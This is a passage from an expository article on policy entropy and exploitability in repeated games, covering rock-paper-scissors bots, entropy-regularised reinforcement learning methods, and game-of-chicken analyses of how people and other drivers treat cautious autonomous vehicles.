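A player who alternates between heads and tails plays each equally often, so the move frequencies have 1 bit of entropy, the same as a fair coin. Given the history, however, the entropy is zero, and an opponent who remembers the last round can win every time. Entropy in a repeated game therefore has to be conditioned on the history.

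Even the correct entropy can rank two strategies the wrong way round. Take rock-paper-scissors, but let rock win 2 instead of 1 when it beats scissors. Against a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent earns on average

- 2s − p by playing rock,
- r − s by playing paper,
- p − 2r by playing scissors.

In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner takes 2 points from the loser for a win with rock and 1 point for any other win. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent's expected gain per round is 2s − p from always playing rock, r − s from always playing paper, and p − 2r from always playing scissors. The game is symmetric and worth 0 at equilibrium, so the player's exploitability is the largest of these three gains. Uniform play has the maximum entropy, 1.58 bits, but loses an average of 1/3 of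 a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock. All three gains are zero only if r = s and p = 2s, which gives the equilibrium (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), where the extra paper offsets rock's larger payoff. This strategy has only 1.5 bits of entropy, but no opponent can gain from it on average.

In some games, a player can be completely predictable without being at a disadvantage. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does, so knowing it in advance doesn't help the opponent. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) gives an example from Dark Hex. On a 3 × 3 board, the first player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with stones, while the second tries to connect left to right. Neither sees the other's stones, and a player who picks an occupied cell learns that it is occupied and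 picks again. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy, a list of cells to try in order at each stage, that wins every game for the first player, even against an opponent who has memorised it. Because the strategy is deterministic, its policy entropy is zero.

That strategy doesn't carry over to a variant in which a player who picks an occupied cell loses a turn. There, the first player's average score at equilibrium falls from 1, a certain win, to 0.38.

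### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

Exploitability measures a player's worst case, but most opponents don't play a best response, and a player may want to beat them too. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures both worst-case and average performance, using 43 bots from programming competitions in the early 2000s. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds of the ordinary game, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. A bot's population return is its average score per match against a randomly chosen bot. Its within-population exploitability is its average loss to whichever of the 43 bots does best against it.

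Several bots follow rules simple enough to calculate their entropy directly. The table compares these calculated values with the measured losses.

| Rule | Entropy of overall frequencies (bits) | Entropy given the history (bits) | Loss per match to the best bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.2 |
| Repeats its last action 12% of the time, otherwise switches at random | 1.58 | 1.41 | 316 |
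| 20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors | 1.37 | 1.37 | 400 |
| Never repeats its last action, switches at random | 1.58 | 1.00 | 497 |
| Rotates through rock, paper and scissors | 1.58 | 0 | 998 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Entropy given the history ranks these six bots almost in order of their losses, because the equilibrium of the ordinary game is uniform. Entropy computed from overall frequencies is much less useful, since four of the bots have the same 1.58 bits but losses ranging from 1.2 to 998.

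PIBOT would break the pattern because it plays a fixed sequence derived from the digits of pi, so its entropy given the history is zero, but its worst result was a loss of 81. An opponent who knew the sequence would win all 1,000 rounds, but none of the other bots knew it. Within-population exploitability counts only weaknesses that some bot in the population can use, so it misses this one. On average, within-population exploitability was 75% of the loss that opponents trained against each bot could inflict.

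Rock, paper and scissors all earn zero on average against the random bot, which plays uniformly, so every opponent breaks even with it on average. This makes the bot safe but also keeps it from winning much. Its population return was 0.2. For example, it breaks even against the bot that always plays rock, although playing paper would win every round.

To win more, a bot has to predict its opponent and act on the prediction, which can make its own choices predictable. GREENBERG, the winner of the second competition, managed this tradeoff best, with a population return of 288 and a worst loss of 3.6. It extends an earlier winner, IOCAINEBOT, which runs many predictors at once, including random guessing, and applies several levels of "they think that I think" reasoning. IOCAINEBOT then plays whichever strategy would have done best so far.

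Lanctot and colleagues also measured predictability directly by training a separate neural network for each bot to predict its next action from recent rounds. The network for the always-rock bot was right every time. For the bots from the competitions, accuracy ranged from 48% for MARKOVBAILS to 94% for PETERBOT, compared with 33% for uniformly random play. Against their worst opponents, PETERBOT lost 928 and MARKOVBAILS lost only 18.

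A loss of 18 points is small for a bot that a network can predict 48% of the time. If the network's mistakes split evenly between ties and losses, acting on its predictions would earn about 220 points a match. The gap is probably because a bot becomes predictable when it exploits an opponent. For example, MARKOVBAILS should settle on paper against an opponent that always plays rock. A network can easily learn this pattern, but the opponent can't profit from it without giving up rock, and then the pattern changes. Prediction accuracy in one set of matches is therefore a poor estimate of how much a new opponent could win.

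Many bots share some regularities. A single network trained on games between 30 bots predicted those bots with 69% accuracy and reached 56% in games between 13 bots it had never seen. An opponent may be able to exploit a player it has never met if that player resembles those it has.

How much a deterministic policy loses depends on whether its opponents can predict it. Chinchilla, a large language model with 70 billion parameters, read the history of each match and predicted the opponent's next move, and the program then always played the action that beats that move. This policy has zero entropy given the history, so an opponent with a copy of the model could win every round. Even so, it had a population return of 201 and never lost more than 46 points on average to any of the 43 bots. The smallest version of the model, with 400 million parameters, used the same rule and could be beaten in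 the same way, but it lost 323 to its worst opponent among the bots.

### The entropy coefficient in larger games

In larger games, a program has to learn a good strategy by playing, and ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if one copy of the program comes to favour rock, the other learns to favour paper, the first then moves to scissors, and neither settles on the equilibrium mixture. Many researchers concluded that standard methods such as PPO don't work in games with hidden information, and turned to more complex algorithms from game theory.

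Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief in five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. They used Liar's Dice and two versions each of Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's marks. In one version, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn, and in the other they don't. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, which are the situations a player can tell apart from what they know. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as the average score of a best-responding opponent who plays each role in half the games, so a value of 1 means the policy always loses.

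The study tested seven algorithms with 50 settings each and trained each setting three times in every game, for 5,250 runs. The best five settings for each algorithm and game were then trained ten more times, bringing the total to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. PPO and two related methods produced the least exploitable policies overall. PSRO, which repeatedly trains best responses to a mixture of earlier policies, did much worse. Its median setting had an exploitability of about 0.99 or higher in each of the four board games.

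The entropy coefficient strongly affected the three successful methods, whose average exploitability was lowest with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01, which may explain why PPO did so poorly in earlier comparisons. A coefficient of 0.05 also produced compatible partners in Hanabi, but there it worked by preventing private conventions.

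These are averages over runs in which other settings also varied. The coefficients ranged from about 0.006 to 0.4, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without a bonus. Exploitability rose again at coefficients above the best range, which is consistent with too much randomness also doing harm. The analysis relates exploitability to the training coefficient, not to the finished policy's entropy, which also depends on the game. Rudolph and colleagues add that four of their five games are quite similar and that all the algorithms still seemed to be improving when training stopped.

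### The bias from a permanent bonus

An entropy bonus helps self-play converge, but it also changes the strategies it converges to. With a bonus of weight α, a player gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q(a)/α), where q(a) is the action's expected payoff. Better actions are more likely, but every action has a nonzero probability. When both players follow this rule and each one's payoffs are calculated against the other's noisy strategy, they are in a quantal response equilibrium.

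In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, solving these equations for different values of α gives the following strategies.

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Entropy (bits) | Loss per round to a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.389 | 0.239 | 1.55 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.497 | 0.235 | 1.502 | 0.034 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.5 | 0 |

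The loss shrinks as α decreases but stays above zero while the entropy bonus is on. In matching pennies and ordinary rock-paper-scissors the bias disappears, because the bonus pulls towards uniform play and the equilibrium is already uniform. Testing a training method only on those games would therefore miss the problem.

Magnetic mirror descent, one of the three successful methods in the comparison, makes this pull explicit. At each update it chooses the policy π that maximises

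E[q(a)] − α · KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_old)

The first term is the expected payoff. The second keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy ρ, the magnet, and the third limits the size of each step. If the magnet is uniform over n actions, KL(π‖ρ) equals ln n − H(π), so the second term is an entropy bonus apart from a constant. When the policy stops changing, π_old equals π, the third term no longer has any effect, and what remains is

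π(a) ∝ ρ(a) · exp( q(a)/α )

With a uniform magnet, this is the quantal response equilibrium.

Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) removes the bias by updating the reference policy. It trains with one reference until play settles, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. In the weighted game with α = 0.1, the first round leaves a loss of 0.034 and the second cuts it to about 0.005. When the reference is the Nash equilibrium, the policy stays there because all three actions earn the same.

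According to Holeček and Lisý's *NashDreamer* (2026), R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent converges only to a quantal response equilibrium and so stays exploitable. After limited training, however, R-NaD can be the more exploitable of the two. Holeček and Lisý trained both methods for the same number of updates and estimated exploitability with trained opponents, adding up the results for the two roles. In Goofspiel, a bidding game played here with 13 cards, R-NaD scored 0.36 and magnetic mirror descent 0.73, where lower is better. In Battleship, R-NaD scored 1.16 and magnetic mirror descent 1.02, a difference within the spread between runs. R-NaD did worse than magnetic mirror descent in most of Rudolph and colleagues' tests. At this stage of training, exploitability seems to depend more on how far each method has converged than on the bias of the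 equilibrium it converges to.

The same trade-off appears with very many players. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) gives the example of a crowd in which each person goes left or right and receives a penalty proportional to the number who chose the same side. If everyone picks the best single response to the last outcome, the whole crowd switches sides forever. The stable solution is for each person to choose at random. Cui and Koeppl prove that a high enough weight on entropy guarantees convergence, while a low enough weight guarantees a result close to equilibrium. No single weight is certain to do both. They also found that repeatedly updating the reference policy reduced exploitability.

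### Learning more during the game

Some game-playing programs keep training while they play, concentrating on the situation they have reached. This usually makes them stronger, but it can also move them away from an equilibrium strategy. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if an opponent plays paper 34% of the time and the other two actions 33% each, the best response is to play scissors every time, which gains an average of 0.01 a round. But a player who switches from the equilibrium strategy, which breaks even on average against any opponent, will lose 1 a round as soon as the opponent changes to rock.

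Training against an opponent who plays the exact equilibrium can also leave a policy exploitable. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies in which the matcher earns double when both players choose tails. At equilibrium, both play heads with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, the matcher earns 2/3 on average whatever it does, so further training against this fixed opponent gives it no incentive to keep playing heads with probability 2/3. If it drifts to always playing heads, an opponent who notices can switch to tails and reduce its earnings to zero.

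Kubicek and colleagues prove that a fixed magnet limits the damage. Suppose the program starts from a strategy with exploitability ε, uses it as the magnet with weight α, and retrains until it reaches the new equilibrium. The result then satisfies

exploitability ≤ ε + R · √(4ε/α)

where R is the size of the largest payoff. If the starting strategy is an exact equilibrium, ε is zero and the strategy stays unexploitable. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.2 and payoffs of at most 1, however, the bound is 0.46, which allows a large deterioration. Reducing ε a hundredfold improves the bound only about tenfold, to 0.045.

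The guarantee also requires the program to retrain the strategy for the whole game. A program that retrains only the part it has reached, and plays its old strategy elsewhere, can exceed the bound. In tests on rock-paper-scissors and the modified matching pennies, however, retraining with a fixed magnet kept strategies that started with exploitability below 0.02 close to equilibrium. Moving the magnet removes the bias when both players learn across the whole game, but in these tests it let the strategy gradually turn into a best response to the assumed opponent and become exploitable.

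In games too large for exact calculation, Kubicek and colleagues compared programs by playing them against each other. A program with extra training during play won more than 80% of its Battleship games against one without it. Those wins don't establish that the improved program is harder to exploit, since a strategy can beat one opponent by a wide margin and still have a weakness that another would find. In the smaller games, where they could calculate exploitability, extra training made weak starting strategies harder to exploit, but one of the methods made the strongest ones slightly easier to exploit in two of the three games.

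### Imitating an equilibrium player

A policy can also learn by copying recorded experts. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, show that such a policy can be highly exploitable even if the experts play an equilibrium and the policy reproduces their situations and actions with exactly the same frequencies.

A network that matches an expert in every recorded situation can still be exploited in situations the recordings don't contain. At equilibrium, a player may stay on the usual path because the other player's response would make leaving it unprofitable. Since nobody leaves the path, the recordings never show that response, and a network trained on them may respond differently. An opponent who leaves the path can then gain an amount that grows with the length of the game. Measuring entropy on the recordings can't reveal this problem, because the network and the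 expert have the same action entropy in every recorded situation. Recordings of ordinary traffic probably have a similar gap, since few drivers deliberately test how far another car will give way.

If the experts visit every situation with some probability, a copy that matches their actions everywhere is also an equilibrium. Matching only how often each situation occurs does not guarantee this. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game with three situations in which the wrong actions produce the right frequencies but much lower rewards.

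Real copies are never exact. Let ε be the average difference between the copy's action probabilities and the expert's, added up over the actions, for the player with the largest error. If each expert plays a dominant strategy, the most any player can gain by deviating from the copied strategies is at most

2nε / (1 − γ)²

where n is the number of players and γ is the discount on later rewards. Dominance helps because the expert's strategy remains a best response even when the copies of the other players are slightly wrong. The bound is demanding all the same. With two players, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no deviation can gain more than 200 in total, so the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below 0.005. The copy then has to be within a quarter of a percentage point of the expert's probabilities on average.

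Without dominance, a small copying error can completely change the best response. In matching pennies, the matcher should always play heads if the opponent plays heads 50.1% of the time, and always play tails if the opponent plays heads 49.9% of the time. Bergerault and colleagues argue that regularising the game, for example with an entropy bonus, smooths such jumps. With a bonus of weight 1, the same change would only lower the matcher's own probability of heads from 50.1% to 49.9%.

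## Right of way: when a predictable driver is safe and exploited at once

Two drivers who reach a junction together both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. The drivers' interests partly overlap, whereas players' interests are fully shared in Hanabi and fully opposed in matching pennies. The table uses invented payoffs, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver choosing the row.

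| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the other driver goes with probability p, going earns −10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p on average, and yielding earns 1 − p. These are equal when p = 1/11, so a driver does better to go if p is below 1/11 and to yield if it is above.

The drivers are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when each goes with probability 1/11. Each policy then has an entropy of 0.44 bits and earns 0.91 on average, and the cars crash in 1 of 121 meetings. The payoffs add up to 2 in every outcome except a crash, so crashes are the only reason the drivers' combined average is 1.82 instead of 2.

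The game also has two equilibria in which one driver always goes and the other always yields, so they never crash. Both policies then have zero entropy, but one driver earns 2 at every meeting and the other earns nothing.

### Always yielding and always going

Suppose the other driver knows how often a car goes and makes the best response.

| How often the car goes | Entropy (bits) | Best response | Car earns | Other driver earns | Crashes |
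|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Go | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.29 | Go | −0.5 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.72 | Yield | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Always | 0 | Yield | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In this table, a car that always yields is as predictable and as safe as a car that always goes, but other drivers exploit the car that yields, while the car that goes exploits other drivers. Entropy therefore doesn't measure who gains from a car's predictability. Being predictable can only hurt a player in matching pennies, but it can help a driver at a junction, because another driver who knows that the car will go has a good reason to stop.

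Going first in this way is a commitment that works only if the other driver knows about it. A driver who thinks the car goes less than 1 time in 11 will also go, and the two will crash. If both cars always go, they crash every time they meet.

Real drivers also watch each other as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the meeting as a sequence of moves, including the case where a vehicle's position is the only signal of the driver's intent. A driver can see that the other car is committed once it rolls past the last point where it could stop, and can safely go if it brakes early.

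### Randomness as a defence

In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, randomness protects a player from exploitation. The table shows why it works badly on the road. A car that goes 5% of the time is worse off than one that never goes, because other drivers still gain by pushing in, and the car crashes whenever it doesn't yield. The car is protected only if it goes more than 1/11 of the time, because a best-responding driver then yields.

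Even then, the crash rate stays at zero only if every other driver knows the policy and responds correctly. If 5% of them go regardless, a car that goes 20% of the time crashes in 1% of its meetings, or an average of one crash a day at a hundred meetings a day. A player who tosses a coin in matching pennies loses nothing on average, but a car that randomizes at a junction can deter other drivers only by creating a real risk of collision.

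### What a traffic light adds

Suppose the junction now has a traffic light that is green for each driver half the time. A driver with a green light earns 2 by going and would earn only 1 by yielding. A driver with a red light earns 0 by yielding and would lose 10 by going. Neither gains by disobeying, so both earn 1 on average and never crash. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

Each driver goes half the time, so each driver's choice has an entropy of 1 bit for anyone who can't see the light, more than twice that of the mixed equilibrium. Given the light, the entropy is zero. If the two drivers tossed separate coins, each would still have 1 bit of entropy, but they would crash in a quarter of their meetings and lose 1.75 each on average. The light makes their choices depend on something both can see. An analyst who leaves its colour out of the recorded observations would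 measure the same entropy in both cases.

A rule such as "give way to the right" works in the same way, with the cars' positions as the signal. Over many junctions, each driver sometimes goes first and sometimes waits, so nobody loses out permanently. The car that always yields also avoids crashes, but it does so by giving up its turn every time.

Excessive caution can also undermine a rule. Suppose drivers learn that a certain make of car often stops on green when somebody might push in. A driver facing a red light then does better on average by going than by waiting if the car yields with probability above 10/11.

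### Pedestrians and cautious cars

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies game theory to pedestrians and automated cars at crosswalks. Pedestrians hesitate to step in front of a human driver because they know they may be run over. In The Register's (2016) summary of the argument, they also know, or soon discover, that an automated car will defer to them. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time, the model suggests that pedestrians will be able to "act with impunity" because the cars are risk-averse by design.

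*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) suggests that city districts could become better places to walk, but that automated cars would be slow there, which might discourage people from using them. It describes a hypothetical 2050 in which Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix are gridlocked.

In the junction game, a small change in the driver's behaviour is enough to cause this. If a crash has a payoff of −C instead of −10, the pedestrian does better by stepping out when the probability that the car fails to yield is below 1/(C + 1). With C = 1,000, that threshold is about 1 in 1,000. A human driver who fails to yield 1 time in 100 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and an automated car that fails 1 time in 10,000 has an entropy of 0.0015 bits. Both entropies are close to zero, but a best-responding pedestrian waits for the human driver and walks out in front of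 the automated car.

The argument assumes that pedestrians know these probabilities and care only about safety and time. Habit, politeness and the law may keep many people from exploiting a predictable driver, so the model gives a reason to expect exploitation but does not estimate how common it will be.

### Experiments on exploiting machines

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people take advantage of cooperative machines. Participants recruited through Amazon's online labour market each played one game, for real money, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

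In the study's version of chicken, two players who both cooperated got 70 points each. If only one cooperated, that player got 20 and the other got 100, and if neither did, both got nothing. 69% of participants cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI agent, although similar shares predicted that their partner would cooperate (67% for a person and 70% for an agent). Among those who predicted cooperation, 73% cooperated with a person and 57% with an agent.

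The trust game is a cleaner test because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second choose between 70 each and taking 100, which leaves the first with nothing. Second players chose the equal split with 75% of people but only 34% of AI agents.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table gives the percentage of participants who cooperated in each study.

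| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |
| Chicken | 69 | 56 | – | – |
| Stag hunt | 86 | 80 | – | – |
| Reciprocity (final move) | 43 | 22 | – | – |

In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating. The difference between human and AI partners in this game was not statistically significant, which suggests that the American participants cared more about the extra money than about beating a machine. In the reciprocity game, the partner takes a risk purely as a favour before the participant's final move. Participants who then kept everything felt less guilty if the partner was an AI agent.

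Neither difference in Japan was statistically significant. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. People may therefore exploit the same car less in some countries than in others.

The chicken result is weaker evidence than the trust result. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the chicken game with 214 more people and different descriptions of the agent, more of them cooperated than in the original experiment. They attribute the increase partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution in general, perhaps because of the pandemic.

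The stakes also differ from those on a road. In the experiment, defecting against a partner who cooperates 69% of the time earned 69 points on average and cooperating earned 54.5, so people who cooperated gave up money whether the partner was a person or a machine. With the junction payoffs, going when the other driver yields 69% of the time would lose 1.72 on average, while yielding would earn 0.69. The experiments therefore measure how willing people are to take advantage of a machine when a mistake loses them little.

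Reliable brakes may bring the road closer to those conditions, because the safer a car makes its encounters, the less other people risk by pushing in. The later study describes two cars that meet where a broken-down lorry has narrowed the road. If both push on, they have to brake hard and stop, but they don't collide. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each driver does better by pushing on, whatever the other does. The junction game becomes one too if the automated car always brakes in time and the payoff when both go rises from −10 to, say, 0.5.

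### Cars that count on others to yield

A car can also exploit other drivers' caution. Suppose its planning software predicts how a human driver will respond to each possible manoeuvre, then picks the one with the best predicted outcome. At the junction, the software predicts that the human will yield if the car visibly goes first and will go if the car holds back. The car therefore goes first and earns 2 instead of 0.

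The prediction will sometimes be wrong. If the human fails to respond with probability e, going first has an expected payoff of 2(1 − e) − 10e = 2 − 12e, which stays positive until e reaches one sixth. With these payoffs, the planner would push in even if one human driver in seven failed to respond. To prevent this, an engineer would have to penalise crashes far more heavily in the planner's objective or forbid such manoeuvres.

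Human drivers respond to how an automated car behaves. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) estimates when drivers accelerate and brake at an intersection around three types of automated car, called Yield, Contingent and NoYield. In one scenario, drivers accelerated early when they met the Yield car and gave way to the other two, neither of which yielded there. In another, they again set off earlier with the Yield car. These results fit the game's prediction that a car's caution encourages others to go. However, they concern who crosses first, and don't show that a planner could safely rely on people to stop.

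### Evidence from the road

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises three studies of how people drive near automated cars. In a field experiment, Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an automated car, and attributed this to drivers exploiting its defensive driving. Rahmati and colleagues found that people kept a shorter headway (the gap to the vehicle in front) behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one. Wen and colleagues found the same in recordings from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company.

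The shorter headways could reflect exploitation, but a driver may also follow closely because the car in front is smooth and easy to anticipate, which is a benefit of predictability. Cutting into a small gap ahead of an automated car is better evidence of exploitation, since the car may have to brake. We would still need to know whether the driver recognised the car as automated and would have left a human driver more room.

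Reports of people blocking robotaxis are mostly anecdotal. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a man attacking a Waymo in San Francisco for about six minutes in January 2026 with three passengers inside. The car wouldn't drive off while he stood nearby, and Waymo's support staff refused to move it remotely. In 2024, two men stood in front of another Waymo and harassed the woman inside. Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence".

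In September 2026, people in Austin filmed themselves jumping in front of Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, to see whether it would stop. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa mentions dozens of such clips in *Нова опасна мания в САЩ*. Carscoops warned readers in the headline of *PSA* (2026) not to "play chicken" with the car.

These incidents show that some people know the cars stop and exploit this. We can't calculate a rate from them, because nobody counted the people who walked past without interfering. The motives also differ from those in the junction game, since someone who wants to frighten passengers or make a video gains nothing by getting across first. Ordinary queue-jumping is closer to the game but makes less striking footage. One participant in the interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that another vehicle may cut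 in while a robotaxi hesitates and keep it from moving. This is a user's impression, and the study didn't measure how often it happens.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco and said that overly passive cars become disruptive. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

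Waymo also says that assertive driving makes its cars more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. That could be true even if the cars' entropy stayed the same, because a car that takes its right of way when people expect it to surprises them less than one that always waits.

Assertive driving also creates problems for pedestrians. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Such rolling starts are technically against the rules, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). Another Waymo surprised a man Bindley interviewed by accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

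Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do, but that figure doesn't compare its cars before and after they became more assertive. None of these accounts measures whether other drivers now cut in less often. To find out, an operator could run the cautious and the assertive software on the same streets at the same hours and count cut-ins, hard braking and near misses for each.

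### Training a car and pedestrians together

Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, trained a simulated car together with 12 pedestrians, using a multi-agent version of PPO. The map has a four-way intersection and a T-junction, and the car can drive at up to 8.33 metres a second (30 km/h). Each pedestrian repeatedly chooses to go or wait, and one who goes may use a crosswalk or jaywalk. Each also has a personal trait, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that the car can't observe. The probability of jaywalking is a quarter of that trait's value.

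The car reached its goal in 78% of 500 test episodes and hit a pedestrian in 14%. Its average speed was 8.08 metres a second within 3 metres of a jaywalker, and 5.43 within 3 metres of a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Aryan and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the car had not anticipated the jaywalkers. Crosswalks are in fixed places, so the car can slow down for them in advance.

A pedestrian's hidden trait accounts for little of the uncertainty about whether they will jaywalk. On average, a crossing pedestrian jaywalks with probability 0.125, which gives an entropy of 0.54 bits. If the car knew each pedestrian's trait, the average entropy would still be 0.50 bits, by the same mixture identity that applied to unknown driving policies. This remaining uncertainty comes from the random draw at each crossing.

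Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but was involved in 62% of collisions, so a jaywalking crossing was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision as any other crossing. Yet removing jaywalking barely lowered the collision rate. When Aryan and colleagues varied the share of jaywalking, the rate was 15% with none, 16% at the default share, 18% at 30% and 28% at 50%. Without jaywalking, the same pedestrians use the crosswalks, and the car evidently hits some of them there.

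Training the car and the pedestrians together led to fewer collisions than training the car alone among scripted pedestrians who never wait. This was partly because the trained pedestrians learned to give way.

| Car | Collisions with pedestrians who never wait (%) | Collisions with trained pedestrians (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 20 | 16 |
| Trained with pedestrians | 16 | 14 |

The car trained alone had fewer collisions among trained pedestrians, although its policy was unchanged. These pedestrians lose 25 points in a collision and earn a small bonus for waiting near a fast-approaching car, while the car earns nothing for stopping. As in the game of chicken, a side learns to yield when the other is likely to keep going. Pedestrians therefore give up time for part of the gain in safety, and it is hard to tell how much they would have waited without the bonus.

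Aryan and colleagues describe the shared training as a way to generate test scenarios and don't claim that real pedestrians learn this way. They tested on one artificial map and report no action entropies for the car or the pedestrians, so we can't tell from the speed gap whether the trained policies became more or less random.

### How drivers treat an unpredictable neighbour

If drivers push in front of a predictable car, they might keep away from an unpredictable one. In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) looked for this effect in recorded lane changes on American and German highways. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. One version of the reward contained ordinary considerations, such as time to collision and the speed of traffic. The other also gave more weight to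 a possible collision with a neighbouring car if an existing prediction model had just forecast that car's movements badly.

On 163 lane changes not used in training, the model that took unpredictability into account came closer to the human driver's path than the one that did not. The average improvement was 5.86%, or roughly 0.3 metres on an error of 4.4 metres, and it ranged from about 1% to 14% across the data sets. In one case, a car in the target lane sped up to close the gap. The human driver and the first model both held back, while the other model cut in.

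The improvement is small, and Samavi and colleagues point out that almost any additional feature might have improved the fit. Erratic driving was also rare in the recordings. The study is suggestive evidence that people leave more room around cars they can't predict, but it doesn't establish the cause.

Such caution makes sense in the game. A driver who can't tell what a neighbour will do, and puts the chance that the neighbour will go at one half, should yield, because that chance is far above the threshold of 1/11. Other drivers could be as cautious around a car with a deterministic policy and an unfamiliar style as around one that acts at random, until they learn its habits and whether it yields.

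## How multi-agent and adversarial training change entropy

Training usually lowers a policy's entropy because it shifts probability towards the actions that bring more reward. Other learning agents, including adversaries, change the reward each action brings, so training among them can make entropy fall faster or make it rise.

### Why entropy falls during training

A new network has no reason to prefer any action, so its policy starts close to uniform, with entropy near the maximum. In an idealised version of PPO, with no clipping and no entropy bonus, the logarithm of each action's probability then grows at a rate equal to its advantage A(a). The entropy then changes at the rate

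dH/dt = −Σ π(a) A(a) ln π(a)

Training lowers a policy's entropy when the actions it already favours are the better ones, and raises it when a rare action is better. Suppose a car responds to a hazard by braking 90% of the time and swerving 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. If swerving becomes the better choice, entropy rises to 1 bit when the two actions are equally likely, then falls as the policy comes to favour swerving. An adversary that makes a favoured action worse can therefore raise entropy temporarily, even if the policy ends up as predictable as before.

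Random noise in training also lowers entropy. If two actions are equally good but the advantage estimates are noisy, each update moves the probabilities a little in a random direction. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so a step in one direction lowers it more than an equal step in the other raises it, and the expected entropy falls even if the steps cancel out on average.

An entropy bonus limits the fall. For a single decision in which action a has value Q(a), the objective is

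Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π)

Let Z be the sum of exp(Q(a)/α) over all actions, and let π*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z. Then Q(a) = α ln π*(a) + α ln Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

α ln Z − α KL(π‖π*)

This is largest when π equals π*, which gives the earlier formula for the odds between two actions. With two actions, the entropy depends only on the difference between their values, divided by α.

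| Value gap | Entropy with α = 0.1 (bits) | Entropy with α = 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.53 |

### Three effects of an adversary

An adversary changes the values in this formula, which changes the entropy. The following examples are derived from invented payoffs, not measured, and all use α = 0.1.

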